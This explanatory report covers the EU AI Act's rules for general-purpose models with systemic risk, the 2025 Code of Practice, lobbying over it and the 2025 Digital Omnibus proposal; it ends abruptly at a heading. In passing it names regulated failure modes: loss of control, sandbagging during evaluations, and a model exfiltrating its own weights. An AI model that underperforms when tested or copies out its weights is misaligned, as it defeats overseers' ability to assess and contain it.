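# The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk in European politics since 2024

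## What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, the last in August 2028. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or guiding a medical device. One chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The strictest duties in that chapter apply only to companies with the most capable models. The Act classifies these as models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities.

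Since 2024 the European Commission and many national governments have prioritized cutting regulation to improve competitiveness. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses by a year or more. The Act's rules for models kept their original dates, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### How the EU makes a law

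The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws. A proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments sit. Both can amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text. Each first settles its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in private talks, called trilogues, to work out a compromise.

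The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months, and the government that holds it drafts their compromise texts. This gives even a small country some influence over what a law covers.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Amending it requires the same procedure as passing it, with a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a large majority of governments. The Commission can adjust a few technical details on its own, including the threshold for systemic risk.

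### How the Act sorts AI

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by the harm they might do. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a guide for company leaders, lists four. The top tier covers practices the Act bans, including manipulative techniques, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The newest ban covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus introduced this ban, which started to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

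High-risk systems come next, and most of the Act's text is about them. Some are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Others are used for sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and migration. A third tier carries only transparency duties. Users must be told that a chatbot is a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall below all these tiers.

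GPAI models fall outside the tiers because a model alone is not a system. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that a system is a model together with other components, such as a user interface. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, the firm is responsible for the tool under the high-risk rules, and OpenAI is responsible for the model under the rules for GPAI models.

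The Act loosely defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took. A model below the threshold can still qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

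The duties rest on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply even if the company is based outside Europe or offers the model for free, so they cover the large American developers. Offering a model through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also includes models that a company uses only in-house, if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

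### What every provider owes

Every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online edition of the text after the Digital Omnibus, sets them out.

- It must write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, keep that documentation current and hand it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises the model rules.
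- It must give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rightholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

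A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. This first layer of rules covers disclosure and copyright, and mainly benefits regulators, business customers and rightholders. It does not require providers to make their models safer.

Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly do not take on these duties. The European Commission considers a firm the provider of a modified model only if the modification changes the model significantly. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original. Few modifications reach that level at present. A firm that reached it by modifying a model with systemic risk would take on all the duties for the modified model.

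Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from the duty to appoint a representative if they publish the model's parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), its architecture and information on its use under a free and open-source licence. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. It excludes licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. To qualify, the provider also may not charge for the model or host it only on a platform that earns money from advertisements.

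The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, so their providers must meet all the obligations even if they publish the weights. The Act does not resolve a practical difficulty with this rule. A company cannot recall copies of weights it has published, so it has few ways to mitigate a risk it discovers later.

### What providers of models with systemic risk owe in addition

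Article 55 adds four duties, which are the part of the Act that deals with large-scale danger from the technology itself. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a reprint of the law, sets out the first two. First, a provider must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model or defeat its safeguards. Second, the provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether in the model's development, release or use.

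Under the other two duties, a provider must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse.

For AI systems, the Act lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list appears in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's guidelines apply the same list to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. The "self-" covers cases where the model itself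 copies its weights out of the developer's control.

The Act also defines "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale through the products that others build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as examples.

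The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model learns general abilities from a mass of data, and expects providers to assess risks from then until the model goes out of use. This is in tension with Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it to itself could argue that the Act did not apply, at least until its internal use of the model began to affect customers or the public. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the question, because they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

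Article 55 is also short. It does not list the tests a provider must run or set a level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back. Lawmakers left those details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. A provider that does not follow the code must explain to the Commission why its own measures are adequate.

### Which models carry systemic risk

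The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official edition of July 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission says it does not have a fixed level in mind, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Because a relative test is hard to apply in advance, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. That is a hundred times the rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose.

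A provider estimates the total compute before it starts the large training run, which it can do roughly because it has to reserve the hardware in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be months before the model exists. In the notification, it gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains the calculation. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the total, since later training may raise it above the threshold.

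When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, along with facts about the model's design and data. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models despite its compute. Safeguards are not grounds for an exception, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to contain. The Commission treats them as compliance with Article 55. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider objects, and end only if the Commission accepts the argument and informs the provider. If the facts behind that decision later change, the provider must notify the Commission again.

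A provider whose model barely exceeds the 10^25 compute threshold has a better case for exemption in late 2026 than it would have had in 2024, although the threshold has not changed. In assessing an objection, the Commission looks at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model just above it was close to the frontier when lawmakers chose the figure, but may now be some distance behind.

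The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with modest compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It has to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only on new grounds. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

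### Estimating the compute of a model

The European Commission's guidelines accept two methods for estimating training compute. A provider can work from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by the share of that speed they actually reached. Or it can work from the model's design. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a standard approximation is:

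training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more.

The Commission applies the formula to a small unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. For a large model with published figures one can take Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024. Meta gave its size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as about 15.6 trillion tokens:

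6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, but a smaller model could also cross it. Two of the small models in the Commission's annex were trained on 36 trillion tokens, and a dense model trained on that much text would reach 10^25 at roughly 46 billion parameters.

The formula gives the compute for a single training run, but the legal threshold applies to the cumulative total. Providers must add the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can thus have much of a frontier model's ability while its counted compute stays below 10^25. Such a model can enter the class only by designation.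 The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent in the estimate.

The European Commission wrote in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. The group has grown since. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the training of large models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Such counts rest partly on outside estimates because many companies don't disclose their figures, and releases over the past year and a half have presumably raised the total considerably.

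### How the rules entered the Act

None of this was in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which regulated AI by its use. The draft placed few duties on the developer of a model shared by thousands of products, even though such a model may carry risks that are not apparent in any single product. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recalls that the institute and others pointed out this gap in the public consultation of August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

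The Council's Slovenian presidency first suggested in November 2021 that general-purpose AI might need its own rules, and the French presidency developed the idea into a proposal during 2022. In late 2022, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, the member governments agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing a separate, tiered regime for what it called foundation models, roughly equivalent to GPAI models.

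Uuk describes institutions adapting to a new technology, and the sequence of texts supports him, but his account leaves out November 2023, when the rules came closest to disappearing. That month, with the trilogue under way, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. The three governments argued that the risk lay in the applications of AI and that the law should regulate it there. Model developers would instead follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of what their models could do, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a young national champion to consider, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and both firms had lobbied against strict rules for models. The paper was an awkward reversal for France, whose Council presidency had pressed for special treatment of these models the year before.

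Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding duties, and for some weeks the dispute threatened the whole Act. The trilogue of December 2023 ended the dispute with a compromise that still shapes the chapter. The duties are legally binding, and the Commission can fine providers that breach them. The heavier duties apply only to the most capable models. A code supplies the detail, this time as a means of showing compliance with the law. Parliament and the Council gave their final approval in the spring of 2024.

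The full case against the model rules had already been made by November 2023, before the Act passed, and the EU's three largest economies supported it. Opponents argued that the rules burden European developers who are trying to catch up, and that regulation should apply to how AI is used rather than to the models themselves.

### When the duties apply

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices |
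| 2 August 2025 | The model rules, for models new to the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The model rules, for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

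The duties were binding during the first year, but the European Commission could not yet enforce them. Providers had to notify the Commission of their largest models from August 2025, and its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the rest of that first year as a time of informal collaboration with the AI Office's technical staff.

Article 111(3) of the Act sets the 2027 date. The Digital Omnibus appears not to have changed it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes changes to the neighbouring paragraphs, on high-risk systems and on the marking of synthetic content, but none to this one. Providers of these older models will not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

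The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the 2027 deadline applies to models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that released a model in the EU in July 2025 and has kept improving it on the same base could therefore claim that even the latest version has until August 2027 to comply. A model that comes out of a new pre-training run must comply from its first day on the market.

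## The 2025 code of practice and the calls for a pause

The model rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2025, met their first political test in the first half of that year. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had urged the EU to cut regulation, particularly for technology companies, in a report on Europe's competitiveness. The Commission that took office that December made simplifying EU rules one of its main aims. In April 2025 Parliament and the Council postponed parts of two laws on corporate sustainability before most companies had to comply, which became known as "stopping the clock". Opponents of the AI Act soon proposed postponing the model rules too.

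The Code of Practice was the most vulnerable point in the rules, because Article 55 leaves almost all the detail to it. A weak code would have made the systemic-risk duties meaningless even with the law unchanged, and the code's delay gave companies a reason to ask for more time.

### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and to balance gender and geography, according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna,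 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former Member of the European Parliament (MEP).

About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The pace was demanding, and in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned readers not to treat an unchanged passage as settled, since they might not have got to it yet.

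The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties applied.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The chapter's ten commitments describe a process that a company completes before it releases a model and repeats as the model changes.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and limit systemic risks. The core of the framework is a set of risk tiers, which the company defines by measurable model capabilities. At least one must be a tier that its model has not reached. One tier might, for instance, be the ability to guide a person without laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. The company describes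 the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, send it unredacted to the AI Office within five business days and reassess it at least once a year.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies of this kind voluntarily. The chapter made this practice of the leading companies the expected way to meet a legal duty.

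**The risks.** Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
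- *Harmful manipulation:* someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each risk, the company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests have to bring out the model's full abilities. The final *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, asks testers to work at least as hard at this as the people who might misuse the model. It also asks them to guard against "sandbagging", where a model underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

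The company then compares the results with its tiers, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale. This is the strictest commitment in the chapter, but the company decides what counts as acceptable. It has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, which does not approve models before release. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that such discretion, along with industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on providers.

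A company must also have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules of conduct, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

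A signatory to the code must protect its model's weights at least against insiders and against criminal groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights out. A company that expects stronger attackers, such as an intelligence service, must plan for them too. A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

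A company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. If it is acting in good faith, it may send a shorter interim version by that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then file a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

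### What changed between the drafts

The companies objected mainly that the code went beyond the Act. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also wrote to the Commission opposing the code.

The third draft made concessions. The chairs dropped the key performance indicators, numerical measures that the AI Office could have used to check whether a company was keeping its commitments, and said that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The final chapter has ten safety commitments, down from 16 in the third draft, but the duties shrank by less than this suggests because some commitments were merged. For example, the duty to assess risks throughout a model's life was a separate commitment in the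 third draft and is part of the commitment on frameworks in the final text.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, blamed unequal access. Their investigation, reported by Euronews (2025) in April, found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the last phase. The official record partly supports these complaints. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission promised model providers dedicated workshops, but wrote only that the chairs "plan to invite" campaign groups and downstream firms to extra sessions. Proving that the workshops caused particular changes is harder,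 because the chairs had their own reasons to simplify a long text.

The change to the list of risks caused the greatest political trouble. Earlier drafts had required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved this and other risks to fundamental rights to an appendix of risks that companies could choose to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objected within a week in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT also joined other groups in a letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), protesting that the draft had downgraded child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images in the same way.

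On 25 March 2025 the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The signatories included MEPs from four party groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'* that the signatories considered the draft code's ranking of risks contrary to the Act. They also worried that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025).

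The dispute is over the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers harm to fundamental rights but also requires that a risk be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The drafters read the second condition strictly. On their reading, discrimination often doesn't qualify because weak models can discriminate too, whereas help with a biological weapon easily does. The negotiators replied that capability determines only which models are classed as having systemic risk, and that providers of those models must address every serious risk to health, safety, rights or society.

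They got part of what they wanted in the final chapter. Risks to fundamental rights are now one of the five types that signatories must examine, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. But a company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, which it cannot do for the four named risks. The compromise thus favoured the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers over those that most concern rights groups.

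The drafters also wanted the duties to bind only a few companies. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. Some of the chapter's strongest supporters therefore wanted to spare companies that were not at the frontier, as did the advocates of simplification. The chairs and vice-chairs also asked for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and for a safety unit of 100 staff at the AI Office.

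### The calls to stop the clock

Governments were the first to suggest a delay. Poland, which held the Council presidency until the end of June 2025, gave ministers a paper on digital regulation that included the option of pausing the AI Act. *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (Out-Law News, 2025) describes this as a delay to the Act's enforcement provisions and does not distinguish between the model rules and the high-risk rules. In late June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. Tech Defused reported that he found the rules "confusing" and feared they would limit which AI products reached the European market. His main complaint was that the Act would apply before common technical standards existed. This mainly affected the high-risk rules, under which companies would rely on such standards to show compliance. Model providers had the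 code for that purpose, though it was still unfinished.

The demand for a pause that clearly included the model rules came from European chief executives and industry groups, who published an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, on 3 July. They asked for a two-year "clock-stop" that "should apply both to" the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the model rules due in August 2025. They accepted the need for regulation but complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules, and pointed out that companies were about to come under the model rules without having seen the code.

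Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. The full list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* has 50 names, 46 companies and four associations. Alphabet and Meta are not on it, although Tech Defused counted them among the signatories. Most of the companies buy AI or build products on other firms' models, among them Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies. The very few that train general-purpose models themselves include Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and Mistral AI, the French company whose interests had influenced the 2023 negotiations. Mistral was probably the only signatory with models near the threshold for systemic risk, so the letter would have postponed systemic-risk duties that affected hardly any of the companies that signed it.

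The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it would not stop the clock, grant a grace period or pause the rules. King & Spalding (2025), a law firm, so advised its clients that the model rules would apply from 2 August as planned. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported only that the Commission was ruling out a general grace period "at this stage".

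That caution was justified for the high-risk rules. Virkkunen had told Politico that she would decide by the end of August whether to delay them, depending on whether the standards were ready. No similar delay was on offer for the model rules, and by July there was hardly time for one. Only a new law could change their date, and Parliament and the Council had needed nearly seven weeks to postpone the sustainability laws, which was exceptionally fast. The business leaders wrote 30 days before the deadline. A law could still have postponed the Commission's enforcement powers, which began a year later, but the letter's best argument for doing so became much weaker when the code was published on 10 July.

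Politico had also reported that the Commission was thinking of delaying the code's implementation until the end of 2025. But Virkkunen met her own target for publishing it. In a statement carried by ASIS International (2025), she invited all providers to sign, promising them "a clear, collaborative route to compliance". Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiators on the Act and signed the March letter, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal MEP, welcomed the code as a compromise. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* quotes them calling it a "first level of protection", but they worried about its implementation.

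### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member governments, approved the code in August 2025. The largest signatories include Amazon, Google and Microsoft (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI also signed the whole code, as did about 20 smaller firms. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

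Signing has practical advantages. Providers that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Google signed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, citing copyright, delays to approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

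Mistral is listed as a signatory to the letter of 3 July calling for a delay, and The Sun (Malaysia) (2025) also named it in its report. Yet within days of the code's publication, Mistral announced that it would sign the code. These positions are compatible, since a smaller developer had much to gain from two more years, but once the Commission had refused, the code was probably the cheapest way to comply with rules that would apply to Mistral anyway.

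xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported that part of the code but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The chapter with the heaviest duties was the only one xAI would accept, which suggests that much of the industry's resistance to the code concerned copyright and disclosure more than safety testing.

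Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back both frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it. He cited the chief executives' letter in support but did not name the measures he objected to. Some of the chapter's details, such as the 30-day limit on delaying outside evaluators' findings, do not appear in the Act, but the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the front) do mention independent testing as one way to evaluate a model. The chapter also posed a particular difficulty for Meta because it had released its largest models for download, and some of the listed safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted users, do not work for published weights.

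The Commission replied that the code was voluntary but that Meta still had to comply with the Act. Meta would have to prove its compliance in another way and might face closer scrutiny. The refusal had little immediate effect, since fines were more than a year away and Llama 3.1 405B fell under the later deadline for older models.

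## What the Commission's November 2025 proposal did to the model rules

The model rules took effect on 2 August 2025, as the European Commission had insisted they would. On 19 November the Commission first proposed amending the Act. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains 33 numbered amendments, most of which concern high-risk systems. Only one, on codes of practice, changes the text of the model rules. The Commission did not change the duties of model providers, the dates on which they apply or the fines for breaking them.

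### What the proposal left alone

The amendments skip all of these provisions:

- *Articles 51 and 52, with Annex XIII:* how the Act classes a model as having systemic risk, including the compute threshold.
- *Articles 53 and 54:* the duties of every provider, and the EU representative that a foreign provider must appoint.
- *Article 55:* the four systemic-risk duties.
- *Articles 88 to 94:* the Commission's powers over model providers, such as demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and requiring a provider to restrict or withdraw it.
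- *Article 101:* fines on model providers.

The definitions of a GPAI model and of systemic risk also stayed the same. The Commission added definitions only for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the next size up.

The proposal changes Article 113, which sets the date for each part of the Act, but the new paragraphs cover only the high-risk rules and the articles that amend other EU laws. The dates for the model rules, including the start of enforcement in August 2026, stay the same.

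The Commission proposed to extend several concessions for small companies, including a lower ceiling on fines, to small mid-caps. That ceiling is in Article 99, which doesn't govern fines for breaches of the model rules, so a mid-sized European developer would have gained little from it as a provider of models.

The proposal also left open whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company does not release, because it did not change the exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission promised to prioritise guidance on the Act's research exemptions, but its examples were medicines and medical devices.

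### The legal force of the code

The proposal amends only one of the model rules, Article 56, on codes of practice. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office and the governments' AI Board jointly assess whether a code covers the providers' duties. The Commission may then approve the code and give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of national officials votes. The Act doesn't define "general validity", but the natural reading is that an approved code would apply to every provider, including those that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

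The European Commission proposed to give up this power. As its reason, it cited the general principle that the EU should adopt uniform conditions for applying certain rules "only where strictly necessary". It also proposed to give up a similar power over codes on marking AI-generated content, and another to prescribe a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

Read literally, the amendment would have left in place the power to give a code general validity. That power is in the second subparagraph of Article 56(6), and the amendment replaces only the first. The neighbouring amendment on marking cites "Article 56(6), first subparagraph", which makes sense only if a second one remains. This was probably a drafting slip, since the explanatory memorandum and the recitals both describe the power as removed.

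The Commission would have lost little in practice, since it had not used the power for the July 2025 code. It would also have kept a separate power, in Article 56(9), to write common rules for model providers if a code proves inadequate. It had judged the existing code adequate in August, so it had no immediate use for that power either. But the change would have removed the most direct way to make the code's detailed commitments binding on all model providers.

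The same amendment would have shifted some influence from national governments to the Commission, which would have assessed codes by itself while "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

### A wider remit for the AI Office

The changes to Article 75 would have affected model providers more. This article covers the supervision of AI systems, which is mainly the job of national authorities. The Act already gave the AI Office powers over a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The proposal would have made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, except those related to products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Sectoral authorities would have continued to supervise those systems.

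If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. If another company built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

The AI Office would also become the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. These platforms and search engines have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission already oversees them under the Digital Services Act. Supervision of their AI systems would start from the risk assessments and audits that this law already requires. The Commission could use information it obtained while supervising a company under one law to enforce the other only if the company agreed.

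The wider remit came with new powers. The Commission would define the AI Office's enforcement procedures for these systems in an implementing act, including its ability to impose fines. The Commission would also have to test some high-risk systems before they go on sale, at the provider's expense. This applies to systems that need an outside assessment, which appear to be mainly biometric systems because regulated products are excluded. No such check exists for models, however capable they are.

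The European Commission argued that a single supervisor would prevent conflicting national decisions, spare companies from dealing with several authorities and use the AI Office's growing expertise on models. It expected the Office to evaluate a company's models and products together, and mentioned agentic AI, systems that act with some independence, as a particular challenge. This offered the large American developers simpler supervision by a better-informed regulator. The proposal changed who enforces the rules without reducing what they require.

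National governments asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough for this role, and whether it should become a separate agency. The Commission answered in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for a Council working group on 15 December. It pointed out that it already enforces competition law and the Digital Services Act as a political institution. It also argued that the AI Office would have the powers of a national market surveillance authority without being one, so the independence requirements for those authorities would not apply.

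The new work would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, and the Commission estimated that national authorities would together need 117 for the same tasks. The Commission planned to recruit 38 people and move 15 from other duties within the AI Office, at a total cost of about €11.9 million in 2026 and 2027. Moving those 15 to supervise products could have weakened the model rules indirectly by leaving fewer staff to work on models, since the Commission acknowledged that its AI staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act.

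### Extra time for marking generated content

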